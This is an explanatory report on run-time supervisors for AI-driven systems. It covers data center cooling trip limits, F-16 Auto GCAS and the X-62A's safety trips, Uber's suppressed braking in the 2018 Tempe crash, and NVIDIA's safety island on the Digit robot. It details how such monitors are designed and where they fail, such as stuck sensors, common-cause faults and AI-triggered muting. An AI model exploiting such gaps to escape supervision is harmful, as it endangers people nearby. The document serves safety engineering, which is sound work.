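$$T_{\text{trip}} = T_{\text{max}} - r\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} + \tau) - e$$

With the 5-second probe and an error of 1.1°C, the result is 25.65°C, less than a degree above normal. Operators could widen this gap by running the data center colder, but that uses energy the AI is supposed to save. Upsite argues that higher ceilings, more metal surfaces, better separation of hot and cold air, and control of equipment density slow the temperature rise more than colder supply air does.

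No margin protects against a sensor stuck at 25°C, because its reading never reaches the trip temperature. A second sensor can protect against this fault if the local system leaves AI control when the two readings disagree. The monitor should also have sensors separate from the AI's.

Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, found in its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that more than 90% of respondents were very or mostly confident in their operational data. The sensor problems at Luo and colleagues' two sites are still a good reason to check that data before giving an AI control of cooling.

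### Software limits and hard-wired cut-outs

The trip temperature is a number in a program. An engineer can enter it incorrectly, an intruder can change it, and the program can hang. A hard-wired thermal cut-out involves no software, and the AI cannot override it. In a common type, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms and opens an electrical circuit at a fixed temperature.

A cut-out protects equipment from damage or fire, but not the service the equipment provides. Disconnecting overheating servers removes the source of the heat and saves the hardware, but stops the servers' work. A cut-out on a chiller's compressor saves the compressor but stops its cooling, so the data center warms up faster. The plant then needs another chiller to take over.

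The software limit is meant to keep the servers running by increasing cooling before their cut-out acts, so designers should set the cut-out well above it. A cut-out at 27.5°C would shut down servers that the backup cooling could have kept running. Many processors also protect themselves by slowing down when they get hot, which reduces both their heat and their output.

### AI-run cooling in 2026

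Most data center operators still don't want AI to control their cooling. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 31% would let a trained AI adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, though 71% would trust it to analyze sensor data or prioritize alarms.

Suppliers are moving faster. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of vendors offered AI features, and cooling was among the leading uses. But many AI products only give advice. Salivio (2026) reports in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that Aligned Data Centers is deploying a Phaidra product that can read the plant's data but not change its settings.

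*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports 2,000 hours of direct control tests in a working data center, with energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety limits. If violations occur independently, that shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less than once in about four weeks on average. Ali and colleagues' hotel controller covers 104 cooling units but has so far run only in shadow mode, in which it records its commands without carrying them out.

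Phaidra (2026) reports using a learned controller on live, liquid-cooled clusters of AI chips. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, which delays their response by three to five minutes. Phaidra's software responds to the chips' power use instead, which the company says cuts the delay to under 10 seconds and reduces temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%.

Phaidra says operators can use this stability to run their coolant warmer and save energy. But warmer coolant leaves less margin if the AI fails. The conventional controller would take over with its delay of several minutes, and the coolant would already be closer to the limit than that controller was designed for. Before raising the temperature, operators need to test whether the conventional controller can handle a sudden jump in load from the warmer starting point.

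## Collision avoidance that overrides the pilot or the driving software

A position limit is harder to enforce on a vehicle than on a robot arm, because a vehicle needs room to stop or turn and a person may be steering it. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a supervisor that takes the controls from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Uber's test cars came from the factory with a supervisor that could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's own software was driving. In March 2018 one of those cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona.

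### When a fighter has to pull up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that runs in the background throughout the flight.

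Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works. The software predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, the software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from over 3 miles to below 4,400 feet. It was less than four seconds from the ground when Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive.

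A simplified calculation gives the height the aircraft needs. If it dives at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, takes a time $t_{\text{roll}}$ to roll upright and then pulls $n$ g, it loses about

$$v \sin\gamma \; t_{\text{roll}} + \frac{v^2 (1 - \cos\gamma)}{(n-1)\,g}$$

The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost while the path curves back to level. The second term uses $n-1$ instead of $n$ because gravity cancels about one g of the pull. At 250 meters per second in a 30-degree dive, with one second for the roll and a 5 g pull, the two terms are 125 and 213 meters. The aircraft has to start recovering about 340 meters above flat ground, 2.7 seconds before it would hit. Rising ground or an error in the map adds to the height needed.

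A system that only warns the pilot has to act earlier than one that takes control. If the pilot needs two seconds to understand the warning and move the stick, the warning has to sound at about 590 meters. A pilot on a low attack run might still be in full control at that height, and the warning would be a false alarm. At 340 meters a pilot has no time left to react, so one who meant to pull up would already have done so. Aviation Today (2018) describes the same principle, in which the system takes over only once the aircraft has passed the point where a pilot could respond.

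### Preventing collisions comes third

Shapiro lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, which includes never exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

That order makes sense if pilots can turn the system off. Operators often ignore or disable warning systems that give many false alarms, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration on bringing the system to small private airplanes. Small airplanes with warning systems still crash into terrain. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) argue in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*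 that researchers have paid the problem too little attention.

The Air Force's final test flight crossed Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada at low level to look for unwarranted "fly-ups", according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If failures are independent, the failure rate is below about one in 560 fly-ups, with 95% confidence. That is good for a last resort but far from proof that the system will always work.

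A stronger pull also reduces false trips, because it lets the aircraft get closer to the ground before the system has to act. LeClair and colleagues note that autopilots in civil aircraft generally stay below 2 g. At 2 g, the fighter in the example would need about 980 meters instead of 340. A light airplane diving at the same angle at 60 meters per second would need only about 80 meters, so the weaker pull matters less there. In their test flights, letting the software choose among several escape paths further reduced the force it needed.

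LeClair and colleagues also accept that the system will occasionally create danger where there was none. They propose judging it by a risk ratio, which compares the risk of a collision with and without the system. If it prevented 98 of 100 collisions but caused one new one, there would be three collisions instead of 100, a ratio of 0.03. To guard against the system's mistakes, they still want it to send its commands through an autopilot that independently limits how sharply the aircraft can respond, and they want the pilot to be able to disconnect the system at once.

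Defence Blog reports that the F-16 system also has an override. Mark Skoog of NASA, who worked on the system, says pilots were easier to persuade than their commanders. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, he recalls pilots telling him, "Take me out of the loop," because they reasoned that anyone with a split second left had already misunderstood the situation.

### Saves, and crashes that still happened

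The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. These counts are good evidence that the system works in service, since each save is a flight that would probably have ended in a crash.

The laboratory's other claim, that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes into terrain, is harder to check because it requires counting the equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, as well as the saves. The program has had trouble with incomplete statistics before. Shapiro reports that the Air Force halted it in the 1990s based on accident data, and that Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the decision in 2003, found the data unusable because they left out flying hours.

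Some pilots died before the system reached the fleet. Air Force Magazine describes the death of a pilot named LaCourse in 2014, when the Air Force had only begun the retrofit. That same month, the system made its first save when it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing run.

Two later crashes involved faulty navigation data. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot became disoriented while flying through cloud at night over Michigan and crashed. *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) identifies the disorientation as the cause and a degraded GPS signal as a contributing factor. In December 2023, another F-16 lost its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit in bad weather off South Korea, and the backup failed too. The pilot ejected safely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024).

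These crashes point to a likely common-cause failure, but they are not evidence that Auto GCAS failed, because neither account lists it as a cause. A disoriented pilot and a supervisor that looks up the aircraft's position on a terrain map both depend on the navigation data, so a navigation fault in cloud could mislead both at once.

### An F-16 flown by AI

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA let neural networks fly it. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that a set of "safety trips" dating from the 1990s supervises the networks and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the safety trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilize the aircraft and hand control to a human safety pilot.

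Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the handover is unsettling because "things still look like they're going bad initially". But the system protected the aircraft so well that the school left it unchanged for the AI flights and rated them all low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

The team could change everything else quickly because they left the supervisor alone. They made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). DARPA (2023) acknowledges that the first flights differed in some ways from the simulations. The safety case could hold despite such differences because, like the guarantee Wan and colleagues derived, it did not depend on how good the AI was.

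In September 2023 the AI flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots, who could disengage the AI independently, never had to do so during the dogfights. That statement covers only the pilots' own switch and does not include the number of automatic safety trips, which would better measure how often the AI approached a limit. DARPA's program manager declined to say who won, citing classification, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

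*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a newer type of neural network and had it flying live within six months. It also points out that the X-62A has no real combat sensors and faces only cooperative opponents, so its record is weak evidence of how an AI would behave in a real fight.

### Sharing control instead of switching

A safety trip ends the test point it interrupts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a supervisor on the X-62A that takes control gradually. Many times a second, it simulates a backup maneuver, a level turn through 180 degrees, starting from the aircraft's present state. The smallest margin to any limit during that simulated turn is $h$. The supervisor then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a weight of

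$$\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how early it steps in. If $\beta$ is 0.05 per meter and the margin is 60 meters, the backup's weight is 5%. At 20 meters it is 37%. If the pilot is pushing the nose down at 0.5 g and the backup is pulling up at 2 g, the aircraft then receives a command of about 1.05 g, which is close to level flight. With no margin left, the backup has full control.

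In September 2024 a pilot flew 14 such tests and tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet and did not cross a virtual fence on the map. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the supervisor limited the command and the aircraft overshot it. When the pilot kept pushing toward the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the supervisor. The supervisor also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

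Blending can be dangerous because if the pilot swerves left around an obstacle and the backup turns right, an equal blend of the two commands steers straight at it. Singletary and colleagues prove that their blend is still safe, since the backup takes full control while there is time for it to work. The proof assumes a simplified aircraft and no wind, and the overshoots show that the real aircraft behaves differently. Singletary also runs a company that turns this kind of research into products.

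The software can supervise an AI in the same way, but these flights had a human at the controls. The closest published test with an AI is a simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), where a neural network flew a detailed computer model of the X-62A while a related supervisor steered it away from another aircraft.

### ASTM F3269

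Aviation engineers call this kind of supervision run-time assurance, which is essentially the Simplex architecture. The standard for it is ASTM F3269, whose 2021 edition describes methods to "safely bound" aircraft systems that contain complex functions. These methods limit what the complex function can do to the aircraft, which makes them suitable for neural networks.

A supervisor that follows this approach can still have faults. NASA designed a software framework around run-time assurance with this standard in mind, and LeClair and colleagues flew it on a small airplane for 61 hours. The software avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and rarely activated unnecessarily, but the flights also revealed critical deficiencies in it.

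A collision-avoidance supervisor needs its own tests. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes a hypothetical flight in which a neural network rejoins a formation under such a supervisor. The plan includes flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network so that engineers can deliberately trigger the supervisor. It also requires a safety pilot on standby, clear weather and a minimum altitude that rules out hitting the ground.

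### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted its car, a 2017 Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software. On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour (mph) with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

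| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
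| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, but braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But the software discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it kept treating a person who was steadily crossing the road as a new object. It also had no category for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

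### A second of deliberate delay

When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her to do so.

After the delay, the software braked hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had also capped deceleration at 7 meters per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 meters per second squared per second.

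By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the delay began and less than 4 meters away when it ended. Stopping within 22 meters would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 meters per second squared. The car could brake at about 9 on that road, so immediate full braking might have stopped it just in time, or at least made the impact much slower.

If the software had started braking without the delay but kept its limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. Each restriction made the car's reaction to false alarms less violent, but together they left it almost unable to respond to a real emergency.

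Auto GCAS also waits in order to avoid false trips, but it calculates how long it can wait and still recover. Uber's software waited a fixed one second, even when braking could not safely be delayed that long.

### Why the Volvo's own brakes were off

The XC90 came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person drove but switched off when Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. And the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from Volvo's system and Uber's software.

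Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and two of the system's specifications make its results look somewhat optimistic. The system handled pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at that moment, and it could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph, which would leave an impact at about 15 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing center, re-created the crash on a track with a dummy and a standard XC90 at the correct speed, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before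 hitting it. The factory system would probably have saved Herzberg's life, or at least given her a much better chance of surviving.

It would have done so without interpreting the scene any better than Uber's software did. It would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, but it would have braked at nearly full force and without delay.

### The operator as the last supervisor

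With the factory braking off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator. She was streaming a television show, according to phone records. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blames Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs.

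People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and the NTSB notes that they get worse as the automation gets better. Uber's car had driven that route for 19 minutes without trouble since the operator last took over, and the fleet had completed the route about 50,000 times. In late 2017, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings.

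The X-62A's safety pilots had a much easier job than Uber's operator. A computer detected that the aircraft was approaching a limit, disconnected the AI and steadied the aircraft before handing them control. Uber's operator had to notice the hazard herself, decide that the software had missed it and stop the car within a few seconds.

### Who decides, and what a false trip costs

Two controllers connected to the same brakes or control surfaces will sometimes issue conflicting commands, so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority. On the F-16, Auto GCAS takes control if the pilot fails to act, but the pilot can override it. On the X-62A, a safety trip overrides the AI. Volvo's brake module had no such priority rule, and the companies avoided the conflict by removing the module, although it was the simpler and better-tested of the two controllers.

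A workable rule for brakes might be to follow whichever controller commands more braking. This works well when the road behind is empty, but hard braking leaves the tires less grip for steering, so the rule could prevent a swerve that would have avoided the collision. After the crash that killed Herzberg, Uber and Volvo agreed on a priority that depends on the circumstances, and Uber moved its radars to another frequency. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, both systems could run together.

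False trips are the harder problem, because real emergencies are so rare. If a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 miles and its supervisor brakes needlessly once in 1,000 miles, then 100 of every 101 hard stops are false. Even if false stops become ten times rarer, there are still ten for each real one. Operators and test engineers will be tempted to switch off a supervisor that keeps interrupting their drives. False stops can also cause accidents. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB's figures do not include how many of these followed hard braking.

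Uber eventually removed its one-second delay by shortening it in steps while monitoring false alarms, and reported no increase in them. It was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster roads. The lower speed was also a large part of the improvement. At 25 mph, a car 22 meters from a pedestrian could take one second to confirm the hazard, brake at 9 meters per second squared and still stop with about 4 meters to spare.

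## A safety processor on the AI chip of a humanoid robot

NVIDIA's IGX Thor is a computer module for robots. Its main chip runs the AI and also contains a separate safety processor. In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines the module with safety software derived from its products for self-driving cars (NVIDIA, 2026). Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robot Digit carries bins and parts in warehouses and factories, was the first robot maker to adopt it.

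Agility unveiled the latest version, Digit 5, in September 2026. It is 5 feet 11 inches (1.8 meters) tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). Agility designed it to work near people without a fence, which makes supervision harder because cutting the power can make the robot fall on someone, and because the supervisor needs AI to recognize nearby people.

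### The safety island and the microcontroller

The main part of the Thor chip has 14 processor cores and a graphics processor, and it can do up to 2,070 trillion low-precision calculations a second. The safety island, in one corner of the design, is a small group of processors with their own memory, clocks, power rail and input and output connections. It keeps running if Linux crashes on the main cores. Its clock also stays at the same speed if the main clock slows down, so the island avoids a weakness of the on-chip watchdog timers described earlier.

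NVIDIA rates the island at up to 12 billion simple instructions a second. That is plenty for checking limits but far too little for a large neural network that finds people in camera images, so such a network has to run on the main part of the chip, even when its output is part of a safety function.

A safety microcontroller sits on the carrier board, the circuit board that the module plugs into. Like the monitor chip in the Camry, it is outside the main chip, so it can still respond if that chip fails completely. Designers can also divide the main cores with a hypervisor, running the AI under Linux in one partition and safety functions under QNX, a real-time operating system, in the other.

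### How lockstep works

Safety processors commonly use lockstep to detect their own hardware faults. Two cores receive the same inputs and run the same program, and a comparison circuit checks their outputs at every clock tick. Suppose both cores are calculating the distance to a person 0.41 meters away, and radiation flips one bit in one core, changing its answer to 1.64 meters. The circuit detects the mismatch and raises an error before the robot can act on the wrong number.

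As with the two channels on a robot arm, a mismatch doesn't show which side is right, so the usual response is to restart the processor or put the machine into its safe state. Lockstep also uses two cores to do the work of one, and it doesn't detect bugs in the program both cores run. NVIDIA's product brief calls the island's processors "redundant", which is a broader term than lockstep.

Thor also lets designers pair different kinds of processor, such as the graphics processor with the main cores, or the main cores with the island. Their timing differs, so software has to compare finished results instead of checking at every clock tick. This detects faults later, but two different kinds of processor are less likely to share a design flaw.

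### From a memory error to a stopped motor

If two bits flip in the memory that holds the human-detection network, the memory's error-correcting circuit reports an error it can't repair, because it can typically detect two flipped bits but repair only one. A circuit called the error collator gathers such reports from across the chip, and NVIDIA's software passes them to both the island and the safety microcontroller.

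The safety island can no longer rely on the network, so it sends a stop command over a safety protocol such as FSoE, which adds checks to each message so that the receiver can detect corrupted or missing ones. Agility Robotics announced in 2025 that Digit uses FSoE for signals such as emergency stops. NVIDIA provides the connection, and the robot maker decides how the robot responds. On a robot like Digit, the motors would bring the robot to a stable stop before the safety controller cut their power.

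Each link needs protection against its own failure, so the loss of its signal leads to a stop, as with any watchdog timer. If the island fails, it no longer sends heartbeat signals, and the microcontroller can trigger the response. If the cable between the computer and the motor controllers breaks, the motor controllers no longer receive valid messages and begin the stop themselves.

The electronic part of this sequence is fast. If it takes 10 ms, a robot walking at 1 meter per second moves 1 centimeter in that time. Stopping without falling may take another second, during which the robot covers another 50 centimeters if it slows evenly.

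None of this happens if the hardware is working correctly but the network fails to recognize a person. NVIDIA counts more than 22,000 safety mechanisms on the chip, but these detect only hardware faults.

### Certified, inspected or capable

NVIDIA's documents use several words for the status of these parts, and the differences matter to a buyer.

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Thor chip and Halos Core (the basic safety software), for cars | Inspected by TÜV SÜD for ISO 26262; NVIDIA calls Halos Core certified to automotive standards |
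| Whole Thor chip, random hardware failures | Meets ASIL B; "compatible" up to SIL 2 |
| Safety island | "Compatible" up to SIL 3, or "SIL 3 capable" |
| IGX Thor and Halos OS, for robots | Under inspection by TÜV Rheinland in June 2026 |
| Digit's safety system | Final third-party certification still ahead in June 2026 |

"Capable" means that a part can be used in a safety function of that level if the designer integrates it correctly and the rest of the function is good enough. A SIL 3 island that relies on a SIL 1 sensor does not make a SIL 3 function. The human-detection network also runs on the lower-rated part of the chip.

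NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes IGX as "certified hardware" but refers readers to current third-party documents for the exact configuration and scope. A robot maker should ask for those documents before relying on the claim. News coverage is no substitute, because Quartz (2026) and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) both attribute their descriptions of the technology to the companies.

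NVIDIA also runs a laboratory, accredited by the US body ANAB, that inspects how customers have integrated its products. Customers take the laboratory's report to an outside agency such as TÜV Rheinland for the final certificate. This saves each customer from having the whole platform assessed again. But NVIDIA sells the products that its laboratory inspects, so the outside agency's review is the more important safeguard.

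### One chip or two

Putting the safety processor on the AI chip saves space, wiring and power, all of which are limited on a robot that runs for 90 minutes per charge. The processor can also receive error signals directly from circuits that an external chip could not reach. Its speed is less of an advantage on a walking robot, because responding even 10 ms sooner saves only about a centimeter of travel.

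The drawback is that a single fault can disable both the safety island and the main part of the chip, which is called common-cause failure. The island's own clocks and power rail protect it from a fault in the main part's clock or rail, but not from the chip cracking or overheating, or from a failure of the battery that feeds both rails.

As a rough calculation, suppose the main computer and its supervisor each fail dangerously once per million hours, and a daily test finds any failure. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about 2.4 times per 100 billion hours. If 2% of the failures disable both at once, that happens about 2,000 times per 100 billion hours, more than 800 times as often. Removing something the two processors share would then help much more than making either one more reliable.

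The IGX design is better than a safety island alone because its separate microcontroller sits on the carrier board, not on the shared chip. A supervisor on its own board with its own battery would share still less, but would add weight, cost and cabling. A more distant supervisor can also create a hazard. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics recounts that an early Digit had a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell when communication with the controller failed.

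### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Digit stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, unlike an arm bolted to a bench. Its legs can fold if it loses power, and it tips over if brakes lock every joint in mid-stride.

To estimate the danger, treat Digit 5 as a rigid pole 1.8 meters tall with its weight spread evenly. The center of mass is then 0.9 meters above the floor, and a fall releases

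$$129 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 1{,}140\ \text{joules}$$

This is almost 9,000 times the 0.13 joules that the contact formula for robot arms gives as the limit for a pinned hand. When a pole of length $L$ tips over from upright, its top hits the floor at $\sqrt{3gL}$. For a 1.8-meter pole, that is about 7.3 meters per second, and the pole can strike anyone within 1.8 meters. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could reach farther if it fell with its arms outstretched, carrying its maximum load of 23 kilograms.

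Agility therefore moved the safety controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling. The robot has to put its raised foot down, absorb its forward motion and settle into a stable posture. Sitting or kneeling lowers its center of mass, so it releases less energy if it tips over.

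A controlled stop needs working balance software, sensors and motors. If the balance software is faulty, the supervisor needs a separate fallback controller that can at least lower the robot to the floor. If the battery fails, no software can help, and people are safe only if they are far enough away.

The distance at which the robot must detect a person depends mostly on how it stops. Suppose a person walks toward Digit at 1.6 meters per second while Digit walks toward them at 1 meter per second. If detection and reaction take 0.2 seconds, the gap closes by about 0.5 meters in that time. During a one-second stop, the robot covers another 0.5 meters and the person 1.6. Adding 1.8 meters in case the robot falls at the end of the stop brings the total to about 4.4 meters.

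A person coming around a corner may appear much closer than that. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5 dropping to its knees when this happens. By getting low quickly, the robot shortens the distance at which its fall could hit someone.

### Fences now, and a standard still in draft

So far, Agility has kept people away from its robots with physical barriers. Each Digit at a customer's site works inside a "workcell", and the company says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the barriers are about waist high. The barriers protect people whether or not the robot recognizes them, but they also limit the robot's usefulness. In a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls.

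Agility calls the next step cooperative safety, which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance without barriers. Digit 5 detects people with AI and new sensors, uses lights and sounds to signal that it is about to move, and has an independent safety controller. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is also adding equipment from FORT Robotics, including a handheld pendant that lets a person stop the robot. The pendant is useful as an extra layer, but like Uber's test cars, it depends on someone noticing the danger in time.

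Customers will get early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, probably before the safety standard for such robots arrives. BSI, the British standards body, explained in its proposal for a new standard that the existing ones leave a gap. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of moving around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

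The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It applies to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By June 2026, ISO had circulated a committee draft for comment, an early stage at which the requirements can still change. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard.

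Even the finished standard will not cover homes, shops or other places open to the public. Part 1 covers only the robot, and a planned second part will deal with installing it in a workplace. Agility leads projects in the working group writing the standard. Its experience is valuable there, but it has an interest in requirements that its own robot can meet.

Missing standards are one reason for skepticism, and Koetsier (2026) gives another in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. He argues that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot will handle the rare and ambiguous situations that decide whether it is safe. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies data for training AI. Cass estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in learning systematically from failures in the field. iMerit would profit from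 more spending on such data, but Agility's record supports the concern. Its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours, almost all of them behind barriers, so there is little evidence of how reliably Digit 5 will detect people when the barriers are gone.

### AI inside the supervisor

The supervisors in the earlier sections mostly compare simple measurements with limits, but cooperative safety also requires recognizing people. When Digit walks down an aisle, it has to tell a person from a pillar. A scanner that stopped the robot for every nearby object would be easier to trust, but Digit could then hardly approach the shelves and conveyors where it works. Frequent stops would also add risk, because the robot can fall each time it stops.

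NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint is one open-source design for a supervisor that uses AI. Cameras mounted around a warehouse send images to a neural network, which tracks people and vehicles and reports events such as a worker entering a loading area. Another program combines reports from different cameras and discards those that are too uncertain or too old. The remaining events go to a decision program on the safety island.

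The decision program is a state machine, which has a short list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It can stop a robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its onboard protection. Engineers can check every rule in such a program, which they can't do for the network.

NVIDIA's example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own safety sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the cameras show that the forklift is inside and the loading area is empty, the island mutes the onboard protection and the forklift works at full speed. The island switches the protection back on when a worker steps into the area. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, which is an earlier stage than certifying a working installation.

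A dedicated program monitors the cameras for blocked lenses, lost connections and images unlike those in the network's training data, which can occur when a light goes out. If it finds a problem, the island restores the forklift's onboard protection.

This monitor helps with bad images, but it may not catch a mistake on a good one. If the light is normal and the lens is clean but the network fails to recognize a worker crouching behind a pallet, no event reaches the island. The state machine then follows its rules correctly and leaves the protection off. The island's isolation and SIL 3 capability don't prevent this, because the error is in the information it receives.

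Muting is the risky part of this design, judging by the test that Wan and colleagues' analysis suggests. Letting the AI mute the protection makes the forklift's safety depend on the network, whereas an AI that could only slow or stop the forklift would leave it at least as well protected as before.

The same distinction should apply to uncertain and late reports. The system can safely discard an uncertain report that the area is clear, but not an uncertain report of a worker. A two-second-old report that someone has entered is still a good reason to stop. In a safer design, muting would expire after, say, half a second unless every camera confirmed again that the area was empty, and a report of a person from any one camera would end it. NVIDIA lets customers change these rules, so an assessment has to examine the rules used in each installation.

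Adding cameras helps less if they tend to miss the same workers. If each of two cameras misses one worker in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss a worker once in a million entries. If the second camera misses 10% of the workers the first one missed, perhaps because the same network processes both images, the rate rises to one in 10,000.

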